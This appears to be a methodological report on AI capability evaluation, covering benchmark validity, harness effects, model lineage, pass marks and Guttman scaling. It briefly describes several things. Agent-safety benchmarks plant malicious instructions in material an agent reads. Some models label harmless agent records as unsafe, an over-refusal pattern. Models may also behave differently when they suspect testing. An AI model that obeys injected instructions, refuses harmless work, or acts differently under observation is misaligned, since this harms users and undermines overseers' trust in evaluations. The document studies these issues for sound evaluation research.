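To check for bias, the researchers had experts write strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. Even the experts' arguments scored far below the maximum of 1, but the two sets scored similarly, at 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favor one conclusion.

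Larger models did not reliably score higher. The middle-sized model did best among the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models, and the smallest did best in the Claude 4, GPT-oss and Qwen3 families. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. They therefore also calculated a length-corrected score:

corrected score = score × 1,000 / average length in characters

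With this correction, the largest model came first in every family except Gemini 2.5. But the correction is very strong. A score of 60 for 5,000 characters becomes 12, while 50 for 2,500 characters becomes 20. So whether larger models score higher on normative reasoning depends on how much one penalizes length.

Chiu and colleagues also found little correlation between MoReBench scores and results on tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning, or a ranking based on which answers users prefer. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is a perfect reversal.) This is weak evidence against the idea that moral reasoning simply comes with general ability, because with 14 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.2 runs from about −0.4 to 0.7. The reasoning traces also aren't all of the same kind, because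 companies with closed models usually release only summaries of them.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that much of the apparent weakness comes from the test, because the philosophers wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays. When three leading models were asked for lists too, they covered 84–89% of what was in the philosophers' lists, compared with scores of 68–72% for their open-ended answers. A small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81% with its list but scored 54% for its answers.

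Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. But many of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing the problem, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some people wouldn't count these as moral considerations.

The wording of the criteria had the largest effect. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good responses would include, without being tied to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria broke this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

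This is good evidence that the original scores understated what the models can do. It's weaker evidence that they reason well, because AI models did the rewriting, reviewing and judging, and a more general criterion is easier to meet. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6, a leading one, scored 90.2. The rewritten test probably can't distinguish good reasoning from a competent list of considerations, though Gemma may reason about norms almost as well as Opus. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the method doesn't test whether a recommendation follows coherently from the reasoning before it.

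The text the judge reads also matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked last of 14 models for logical weighing when Chiu and colleagues scored thinking traces, but first overall of 13 models when Zhu and Lazar used the original criteria to score open-ended answers.

Two other tests could supplement MoReBench. Chiu and colleagues made MoReBench-Theory, which has 150 dilemmas that a model must reason through using a given moral theory. It measures whether a model can follow assigned norms, including ones it wouldn't choose. Models averaged 65.9% with Kant's ethics of duty, 64.8% with utilitarianism and 58.0% with virtue ethics. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. A model could list moral considerations very well and still fail a test like that.

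### Do tests of the same thing agree?

A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same capability. It has discriminant validity if its results agree less with tests of different capabilities. For example, two thermometers should agree with each other more than either agrees with a barometer. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959 to check both by measuring every concept with every method. If tests agree only when they share a method, such as multiple choice, they probably measure skill at that method.

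In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models in the same order. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with formatting problems, leaving 48.

Benchmarks for the same safety concept often disagreed. For four of the seven safety concepts (ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior), the benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with capability was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. Among capability benchmarks, tests of reasoning agreed with tests of knowledge about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that the two kinds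 of test don't measure separate things.

BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, may also measure reasoning ability. In one item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may be bad at reasoning. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

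Desai and colleagues estimated that a shared scoring format increased agreement between reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks about twice as much as a shared concept did (0.275 against 0.138). When they compared only tests scored by an AI judge with all other tests, a shared concept no longer increased agreement.

These results don't show that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because bias may be several different things. Desai and colleagues also didn't separate out the general ability that may raise a model's scores on everything, and they left out multi-turn tasks, so their results don't cover agents. Their finding about ethics benchmarks seems to conflict with MoReBench, whose scores hardly correlated with other capabilities. Both could be right, since the tests and models differ. But if a study used only one ethics test, the choice of test would greatly affect how normative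 reasoning appeared to relate to other capabilities.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. In InjecAgent and AgentDojo, an agent encounters malicious instructions hidden in the material it works with. In AgentHarm, someone asks the agent to carry out a harmful task. For the 18 models with results on the three broader tests, the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22.

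Wang and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, because the benchmarks measure different behaviors. The mistake is using one of them as a general measure of safety. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models, 0.89, but it was the worst at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge, correctly identifying only 4% of them. Its AgentHarm score might not reflect caution, since an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails also counts as safe.

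The audit also found that R-Judge's main score rewards a model for doing nothing useful. The score combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" labels are right. A program that labels everything unsafe gets 0.690, which beats five of 21 real models.

Early in the audit, with seven models, Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a trade-off between recognizing harmless records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. So a small sample of models can easily produce what looks like a general relationship between capabilities.

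### An order of tests or an order of capabilities

Poorly matched tests can create a false hierarchy or hide a real one. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has two defensible scores on DeepPlanning's travel tasks and two on MoReBench. The table shows the results when a score of 80 or more counts as a pass.

| Planning score | Normative reasoning score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 61.5 (fully correct plans only) | 73.0 (original criteria) | fails both |
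| 83.2 (partial credit) | 73.0 (original criteria) | passes planning only |
| 61.5 (fully correct plans only) | 90.2 (rewritten criteria) | passes normative reasoning only |
| 83.2 (partial credit) | 90.2 (rewritten criteria) | passes both |

The same model produces every possible pattern, including one that the hierarchy forbids, and the model's abilities are the same in each row. A researcher who combined the partial-credit plans with the original criteria would conclude that planning comes first. One who combined strict plans with the rewritten criteria would conclude the opposite. (The two studies may also have run the model with different settings, which is another thing to match.)

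Researchers can't simply make the tests equally hard, because plans and moral dilemmas have no common unit of difficulty. But they can at least measure each capability with the same formats, so that a format can't make one capability look easier than the others. A matched set might look like this:

| Format | Planning | Self-modeling | Normative reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Pick the plan that reaches the goal | Pick the question it is most likely to get wrong | Pick the action that best fits the norms in an unfamiliar case |
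| Written answer checked by code | Write a plan for a program to simulate | Give a probability of success, to compare with actual results | Decide a case under invented rules that have a priority order |
| Written answer scored by an AI judge | Explain why a plan would fail | Explain which parts of a request its tools can't handle | Work through a dilemma, as in MoReBench |

When a test uses invented rules, code can check a normative answer, but only if the rules settle which norm takes priority. Dilemmas without a settled answer still need a judge.

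### A checklist for choosing tests

- Use at least three tests for each capability, preferably from different developers. If two tests disagree, nobody can tell which one is the odd one out.
- Use the same formats for all three capabilities, with the same tools, time limits and limits on length. Decide in advance whether to give partial credit.
- Keep the other capabilities out of each test, including the planning tests, which shouldn't depend on a model knowing its own limits.
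- Include easy and hard items for every capability, and drop tests that nearly every model passes or fails.
- Run some deliberately stupid strategies, such as always answering "unsafe" or giving the same long list of moral considerations for every dilemma. If one of them scores well, change the scoring.
- Write new items, and scramble names where possible. Add versions in which a small change reverses the right answer, a technique known as concept hacking, to catch models that rely on superficial cues.
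- Have people check a sample of an AI judge's decisions. Chiu and colleagues had two experts grade the same responses independently before they chose a judge.
- Keep the result for every item as well as the totals. As Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, explain, an item that strong models fail more often than weak ones may have a wrong answer key or measure something else, and an average hides this.
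- Check that tests of the same capability agree before looking for an order. If three planning tests rank the models in three different ways, there isn't yet a single planning score to place below or above anything.
- Don't reject a set of tests just because different capabilities correlate. If normative reasoning really depends on planning, their scores should be related. General ability could also produce that relation, and researchers can use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities behind many scores, to help separate the two explanations.

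## Choosing the models and setting the pass marks

After choosing the tests, a researcher has to decide which models to run them on and what score counts as a pass. Either decision can make an order among capabilities appear or disappear.

### What counts as one subject

What counts as one test subject is less clear in AI than in child psychology, because there are at least three candidates. A bare model is a set of trained weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. The same model with a scaffold can also use tools, keep notes and take many turns. A product such as ChatGPT adds the developer's instructions and filters, and the developer may replace the model inside it without notice.

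ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, shows why the choice matters. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as a human baseline.

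ARC Prize runs models in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for OpenAI's September 2026 model at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts.

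| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

So one model has twelve scores, from 17.5% to 99.9%. The scores of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also differ. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 lists it at 100.00%, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard harness. Which model is better at these games also depends on the software around them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2% on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 is ahead in ARC Prize's table, 100.00% to 97.72%.

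OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* (July 2026) reports that the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning between turns and condense old material. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize replied that a single setup keeps comparisons fair. Both are right, and ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, because comparing models under identical conditions is different from measuring the best one model can do.

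The model matters too, so The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%. The public games are somewhat harder than the ones ARC Prize uses for its official scores, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap between 38.3% and 99.9%. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

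A scaffold can also supply part of the capability being tested. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold called Schema, which has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. Schema reached about 99% on the public games without changing the models' weights. Schema's designers supplied much of the planning method, so the score is good evidence that the models and Schema can plan together, but weaker evidence that the models can plan alone. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could run code, and the model wrote its own maze solvers and search programs. Crediting the model with planning seems fairer in that case, though ARC Prize still describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

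Sometimes it isn't clear which model a score belongs to. For Schema's best result, Claude Opus 4.8 played first, Claude Fable 5 replayed any game where Opus scored below 80, and Zeng and colleagues kept the higher score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that switches to different weights six hours into its run.

The hypothesis registered earlier is about systems with a fixed model and scaffold, so each subject is a model together with its scaffold and settings, which must stay the same across all three sets of tests. Suppose a researcher sets the pass mark at 80% and tests GPT-6 Astra's planning on the standard harness but its normative reasoning on the adapter. The model would fail on planning and might well pass on norms. This would look like a violation of the hierarchy, but the change of harness would have caused it.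 If a researcher runs one model in two harnesses, the results should count as two measurements of that model, not as two models.

A regulator who wants to assess what the public uses should test the product rather than the model. But a filter can make a product fail a normative test by blocking the question, or pass it by blocking a bad answer, so these results are weak evidence about whether the model's normative reasoning depends on its planning.

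### A hundred models are not a hundred cases

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies. He argued that certain pairs of customs tend to occur together, and counted each society that had both as further evidence. Francis Galton asked how many of these societies were independent. If ten neighboring peoples had inherited a pair of customs from common ancestors, or copied them from each other, they were closer to one case than to ten. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

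AI has a severe form of this problem, since copying a model takes minutes. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models that anyone can download. Many were variants of a few base models, including fine-tunes (copies with extra training), merges (models that combine the weights of several others) and quantized copies (versions that store the weights less precisely to save memory). Hardy and colleagues warn that treating such entries as independent makes results look more precise than they are and biases them toward the families with the most members.

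Statisticians have a standard formula for how much this costs when all families are the same size:

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of models, *m* is the number in each family, and *ρ* is the correlation between two models from the same family. A hundred models in five families of twenty are equivalent to about six independent models if *ρ* is 0.8, and to about 21 even if *ρ* is only 0.2.

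Lists of leading models have the same problem on a smaller scale. ARC Prize's *Results* has 38 entries from 14 developers, and half of the entries come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Models from different developers aren't independent either, because they learn from overlapping web text and some developers use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Frieder's competition entry runs an open model from Alibaba inside Codex, an agent program from OpenAI, so it is related to other systems from both companies.

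Whether models share a base model matters much more for evidence in favor of a hierarchy than for evidence against one. Suppose a developer happens to train a base model to plan but not to reason about norms, and sixty people fine-tune it for other purposes. All sixty models fit a hierarchy in which planning comes first, but together they are little more evidence for it than one of them alone. A single system that reasons about norms without planning refutes the claim that reasoning about norms depends on planning, even if it shares its base model with many others. Finding the same pattern in sixty related models would only make measurement error a less likely explanation.

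The simplest of three common remedies is to keep one model per lineage, much as George Murdock and Douglas White did with cultures in 1969, when they chose 186 societies to represent the world's cultures for comparisons like Tylor's. The researcher should fix the rule for choosing in advance (for instance, the newest model from each developer), because otherwise it is easy to pick whichever model in each lineage fits the hierarchy. Keeping one model per lineage discards a lot of data, and would reduce ARC Prize's 38 entries to 14.

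A researcher can also keep every model but resample by lineage. They draw whole families at random, allowing repeats, until they have as many families as in the original sample. They then recalculate the result, such as the share of models that fit the proposed order, and repeat both steps thousands of times. If the share varies widely with the families drawn, the evidence depends on a few of them. With only a dozen or so families, however, the resulting range is only approximate.

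Multilevel models use the data most fully. They treat each score as the sum of several parts, such as how hard the test is, how the AI model's family tends to score, how far the model departs from its family, and noise. They can then estimate how much families differ instead of assuming it. They need a reasonable number of families to do this well, and someone has to decide which models belong to each family, which is awkward for a merge of models from two companies.

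Hardy and colleagues used an analysis of this kind to split the variation in leaderboard scores by benchmark, contributor, architecture and type of deployment. Benchmarks accounted for by far the most variation, and contributors came second with about 9%, ahead of architecture and deployment. The contributor share covers who submitted a model, how well they documented it and unrecorded differences in training, so it doesn't mean that some people are simply better at making models. It suggests that grouping models by architecture alone would miss some of what related models have in common.

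They then ran a mixed-effects latent regression, which estimates how model size and training practices relate to underlying abilities while allowing for these group differences. With raw scores, the relationship between size and performance varied so much across groups that its reliability was only 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the estimated general ability, it was 0.97. They also found that as size increases, performance can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another. An order of difficulty found among small models might therefore not hold among large ones, so a sample should include both. These results come from downloadable models tested on fixed sets of questions, and agents may behave differently.

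### How a pass mark can reverse an order

The first section showed that moving a pass mark can make a set of scores fit a cumulative order or stop fitting it. It can also turn the order upside down. Take six imaginary models with these scores:

| Model | Planning | Normative reasoning | Passes at 50% | Passes at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | both | both |
| B | 70 | 90 | both | norms only |
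| C | 65 | 85 | both | norms only |
| D | 60 | 40 | planning only | neither |
| E | 55 | 30 | planning only | neither |
| F | 30 | 20 | neither | neither |

With a pass mark of 50%, five models pass on planning and three on normative reasoning, and every model that passes on normative reasoning also passes on planning. This is a perfect hierarchy with planning at the bottom. With a pass mark of 80%, one model passes on planning and three on normative reasoning, and the one that passes on planning also passes on normative reasoning. The hierarchy is again perfect, but normative reasoning is now at the bottom. Because neither analysis has any exceptions, a researcher who ran only one would see no sign of a problem.

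The reversal happens because the two sets of scores have different shapes. Four of the six planning scores lie between 50 and 80, so the mark decides whether those models pass. No normative score lies between 40 and 85, and the same three models pass whichever mark one uses. Real tests can have a gap like this. Of the 19 models with an ARC-AGI-3 score in ARC Prize's *Results*, only three score between 11% and 96%. Seven pass at 50% and six at 80%. (That column mixes the two harnesses, which probably makes the gap wider than it would otherwise be.)

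A researcher can guard against reversals by registering a range of marks instead of one. A claim that planning comes first should then hold for every combination of marks between, say, 50% and 80% on both tests. The invented data would fail this check. Researchers who study the order in which skills appear during training face the same choice, because a skill "appears" when its score crosses a mark. But reporting a range doesn't make any of the marks meaningful. For that, a mark has to refer to something other than a percentage of the items on a particular test.

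### Marks based on what a task demands

Pass marks could also be set by comparing models with people. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play its games and used the median number of actions among those who finished a level as the baseline. "At least as efficient as the median person who finished" is a clearer standard than "80%". But collecting human results for every test is expensive, and people may find planning puzzles harder than moral dilemmas for reasons that don't apply to AI.

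Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate the tasks instead. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), appeared in *Nature* in 2026. It has 18 scales for what a task requires, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field, or understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0, where the task doesn't require the ability, to 5 and above, and has a written guide that describes every level and gives three examples of it. A language model applied the guides to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues checked its ratings against people's.

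For example, in one puzzle Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. This puzzle might get a 4 for understanding minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. A model's results on items at different levels then give it an ability level on each scale, which makes its failures easier to predict and explain. In an illustration from Zhou and colleagues, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the task's demand is 4.

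This lets a researcher set the pass mark as a difficulty level, such as "handles planning tasks at level 3", instead of a score, such as "scores 80% on the planning test". Suppose that in the invented example every planning item that models B and C missed was at level 4 or above, while the normative test had nothing above level 3. Both models would then pass on both capabilities at level 3, and norms would have come out at the bottom of the order only because the planning items were harder.

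Another advantage is that a system's level doesn't depend on which other systems were in the study. With many psychometric methods, an item's estimated difficulty changes with the population tested, so adding fifty weak models could shift every system's results. Zhou and colleagues designed their scales to avoid this and to leave room above the best current systems.

ADeLe also rates features that make a task harder or easier without changing the ability it requires. One is volume. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more mathematical ability. The all-or-nothing scoring of travel plans in *DeepPlanning* may have a similar effect. Other ratings cover how unusual an item is, because a model may have memorized a common one, and how hard the answer is to guess.

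ADeLe isn't ready for testing the agency hierarchy. Its first version has scales for metacognition, which overlaps with self-modeling, but none for planning or normative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues made the method open to extension, so researchers could add the missing scales. Matching the levels would be harder, because two scales that both run from 0 to 5 may not share a unit. Someone who writes a strict guide for the planning scale and a lenient one for the norms scale will find that norms come first. Researchers could check the match by measuring what share of people can do a level 3 item on each scale. Until someone does this, a level is easier to interpret than a percentage but doesn't settle which capability is harder.

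The evidence for the method also comes from a narrow sample, since the 15 language models Zhou and colleagues tested belong to three families. They found that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while logical reasoning and understanding of other minds improved more in models trained to reason at length. If this holds more widely, the mix of large models and reasoning models in a sample could affect which capability appears to come first.

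### Ceilings, missing scores and lucky runs

Ten models in ARC Prize's *Results* score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of its three benchmarks, a ceiling that prevents the test from separating them. On ARC-AGI-3, the available scores for those models range from 35% to 100%. The choice of setup can also create a ceiling. GPT-6 Astra's scores barely change with reasoning effort on the adapter harness, but they range over 45 points on the standard harness. A researcher who wants to see which capability weakens first would learn more from the standard harness, even though it understates what the model can do.

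Missing scores can bias the results when they aren't random. Half of the 38 models in the same table have no ARC-AGI-3 score, including Claude Opus 5.5, which has 93.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Counting the blank as a failure would make a capable model appear to violate a proposed order. Dropping every incomplete row would also bias the results if expensive or unreliable runs are more likely to be missing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and it counts unfinished tasks as wrong. ARC Prize has also found that technical failures are more common at high reasoning effort. A researcher should record "failed", "did not finish" and "never tested" separately, and check whether the order holds under each way of filling in the missing results.

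Luck matters most near the pass mark. A model that solves 75% of planning tasks in the long run should fail a test with a pass mark of 80%. If the test has only 20 independent items, the model still has a 41% chance of passing. With 200 items, the chance falls to about 6%. Keeping the best of several attempts raises the chance of a false pass. With five tries at the 20-item test, the same model has a 93% chance of passing at least once. If a researcher allows five tries at planning and one at normative reasoning, the extra tries alone will make planning look easier.

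ARC Prize runs each model once per setting, which treats all models alike but leaves some results hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra did worse on the standard harness with low reasoning effort than with none, and a single run can't show whether that is a real effect or chance. To test the hierarchy, researchers should give every subject each test the same number of times, average the results, and report how much the runs differ. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested, so the tests should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible.

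## Testing for a strict order with Guttman scaling

Once a researcher has chosen the tests, systems and pass marks, the results form a table of passes and fails, with a row for each system and a column for each test. In 1944 Louis Guttman published a method for checking how closely such a table fits a cumulative order. He wrote that the method requires "no knowledge of statistics" and gives a picture of the data that a reader can take in at a glance (passages reprinted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal*, 1998).

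### Sorting the table

The researcher sorts the columns from the test most systems pass to the test fewest pass, and the rows from the system with the most passes to the one with the fewest. If the results fit a cumulative order perfectly, the passes fill the upper left of the table and the fails fill the lower right, with a stepped boundary between them. The researcher can then work out which tests a system passed from its total alone. *Método de escalamiento unidimensional de Guttman*, a set of course notes from the University of Valencia, illustrates this with five sums that run from 2 + 3 to 228 + 894. If the sums form a perfect scale, a child who got three right must have got the three easiest right.

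Sorting gives only the difficulty order. The evidence for or against a cumulative order comes from the results that are out of place after sorting. *Scaling of Early Social Cognitive Skills in Typically Developing Infants and Children* used Guttman scaling because its earlier analyses had shown a sequence of tasks for the group as a whole, but had not shown that each child passed the tasks in that sequence.

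### Two ways to count errors

Suppose a system takes four tests, from easiest to hardest, and the results are pass, fail, pass, fail. Guttman counted the smallest number of results that must change to reach an allowed pattern. Here a single change is enough, either the second result to a pass or the third to a fail. Linacre (1992) points out in *Stochastic Guttman Order* that this makes it unclear where the system belongs. The first change puts it with the systems that pass three tests, and the second with those that pass only one.

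The other way of counting errors starts from the system's total passes. This system passed two tests, so the order predicts pass, pass, fail, fail. The actual results differ in the second and third places, which counts as two errors. The Valencia notes credit this method to Goodenough and Edwards, who published it in the 1940s. According to Linacre, the statistics programs SAS and SPSS-X also place systems by their totals.

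### Three coefficients

The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of results that are in the right place:

reproducibility = 1 − errors / (number of systems × number of tests)

Guttman set a floor of 0.90, so at most one result in ten may be out of place.

Lopsided tests can produce high reproducibility without any order. If 95% of systems pass each test, always predicting "pass" will be right for about 95% of the results. Minimal marginal reproducibility measures how well this guessing works. It is the share of systems that got the more common result on each test, averaged across the tests. By Guttman's count, reproducibility cannot be lower than this average, because predicting the more common result on every test always gives an allowed pattern. With the total-score count, it can be lower.

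The coefficient of scalability is how much of the remaining room for improvement the order achieves:

scalability = (reproducibility − minimal marginal reproducibility) / (1 − minimal marginal reproducibility)

The conventional floor is 0.60.

In an example from the Valencia notes, twelve people agree or disagree with five statements about school. Counting errors by total score gives 12 errors in 60 answers, so reproducibility is 0.80. The marginal figure is 0.67, which makes scalability 0.40, and the statements fail on both coefficients. Guttman's method of counting gives six errors in the same answers, which raises reproducibility to 0.90 and scalability to 0.70, so the statements pass on both. A researcher who registers a hypothesis about order should therefore also register how to count the errors.

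### The Autonomous Agency Scale

One recent set of scores for AI systems is small enough to work through by hand. Presgraves (2026), in *The Autonomous Agency Scale*, rates how far a system acts on its own initiative, as opposed to how capable it is. The scale has seven dimensions:

- Cognitive autonomy: thinking and coming up with ideas without a prompt.
- Temporal persistence: keeping memories and a stable identity from one session to the next.
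- Environmental agency: noticing its surroundings, adapting to them and using tools.
- Social agency: starting contact, modeling people's emotions and enforcing boundaries.
- Creative agency: making and publishing work of its own.
- Self-awareness: modeling its own abilities and internal states.
- Goal formation: breaking up tasks, setting objectives and making long-term plans.

Each dimension runs from 0 to 5. At level 1 a system only reacts to triggers, at 2 it follows fixed rules or schedules, at 3 it adapts to its circumstances, at 4 it initiates actions from its own internal state, and at 5 it sets and revises its own goals. None of the six systems that Presgraves scored comes close to level 5. Every level has a yes-or-no test. For goal formation, a system at level 2 breaks an assigned goal into steps from a template, one at level 3 changes those steps as it works, and one at level 4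 pursues long-term objectives that no user gave it.

Every dimension gets two scores. The Active score covers what a system does during a task or conversation, and the Ambient score covers what it does while nobody is using it. To get an Ambient score of 4, a system has to pass the Idle-Gap Test, in which the evaluator removes every prompt, schedule and outside event and checks whether the system still does anything. A program that posts a quote every hour fails, because its clock determines what it does. Presgraves allows a clock that only wakes the system up, provided that what the system does next comes from its internal state and nobody could predict it from the rule alone. This distinction is hard to apply, because people can rarely predict exactly what a language model will write when a timer wakes it.

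The table gives each system's Active score, followed by its Ambient score.

| System | Environmental | Cognitive | Goals | Temporal | Social | Creative | Self-awareness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 3.71 / 3.86 |
| Hermes Agent | 4 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2.43 / 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 4 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2.43 / 0.71 |
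| Claude Code | 4 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2.29 / 0.57 |
| Siri | 3 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1.71 / 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 2 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 1.57 / 0.86 |

Hermes, Manus and Claude Code are agents that carry out tasks such as writing software. They do a lot on their own during a task but much less between tasks, when they act only on a schedule. Airi, a companion program that Presgraves built, is the only system with any Ambient score above 2.

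### The Active scores as a Guttman table

Presgraves recommends reading the scores as a profile and doesn't test whether the dimensions form an order. The Guttman analysis below is this report's own. It uses the Active scores and first codes scores of 3 or more as a pass (1) and lower scores as a fail (0).

| System | Environmental | Cognitive | Goals | Temporal | Social | Creative | Self-awareness | Total |
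|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hermes Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Siri | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Systems passing | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 |

The results form a perfect Guttman pattern. Environmental agency comes first, then cognitive autonomy and goal formation together, then the other four. None of the 42 results departs from this order, so scalability is 1 and reproducibility is also 1, compared with a minimal marginal reproducibility of 0.786.

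Counting 2 or more as a pass gives a different table.

| System | Environmental | Goals | Self-awareness | Temporal | Cognitive | Creative | Social | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airi | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hermes Agent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Code | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Siri | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
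| ChatGPT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Systems passing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 32 |

Claude Code now passes on cognitive autonomy and creative agency but fails on temporal persistence, while Siri and ChatGPT do the reverse, so no order of these three dimensions fits all three systems. Guttman's count gives one error, because changing Claude Code's result for temporal persistence would remove the conflict. The total-score count gives two errors. Since Claude Code passes on five dimensions, the order predicts that it will pass on temporal persistence and fail on either cognitive autonomy or creative agency, which are tied, and both predictions are wrong.

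| Pass mark | Errors | Reproducibility | Minimal marginal reproducibility | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, Guttman's count | 1 | 0.976 | 0.857 | 0.83 |
| 2, total-score count | 2 | 0.952 | 0.857 | 0.67 |
| 3, either count | 0 | 1.000 | 0.786 | 1.00 |

Every row meets the conventional minimums, but with errors counted Guttman's way, reproducibility at a pass mark of 2 was certain to reach the 0.90 minimum. Given how many systems pass on each dimension, there could be at most four errors, so reproducibility would have been at least 0.905 even if the dimensions were unrelated.

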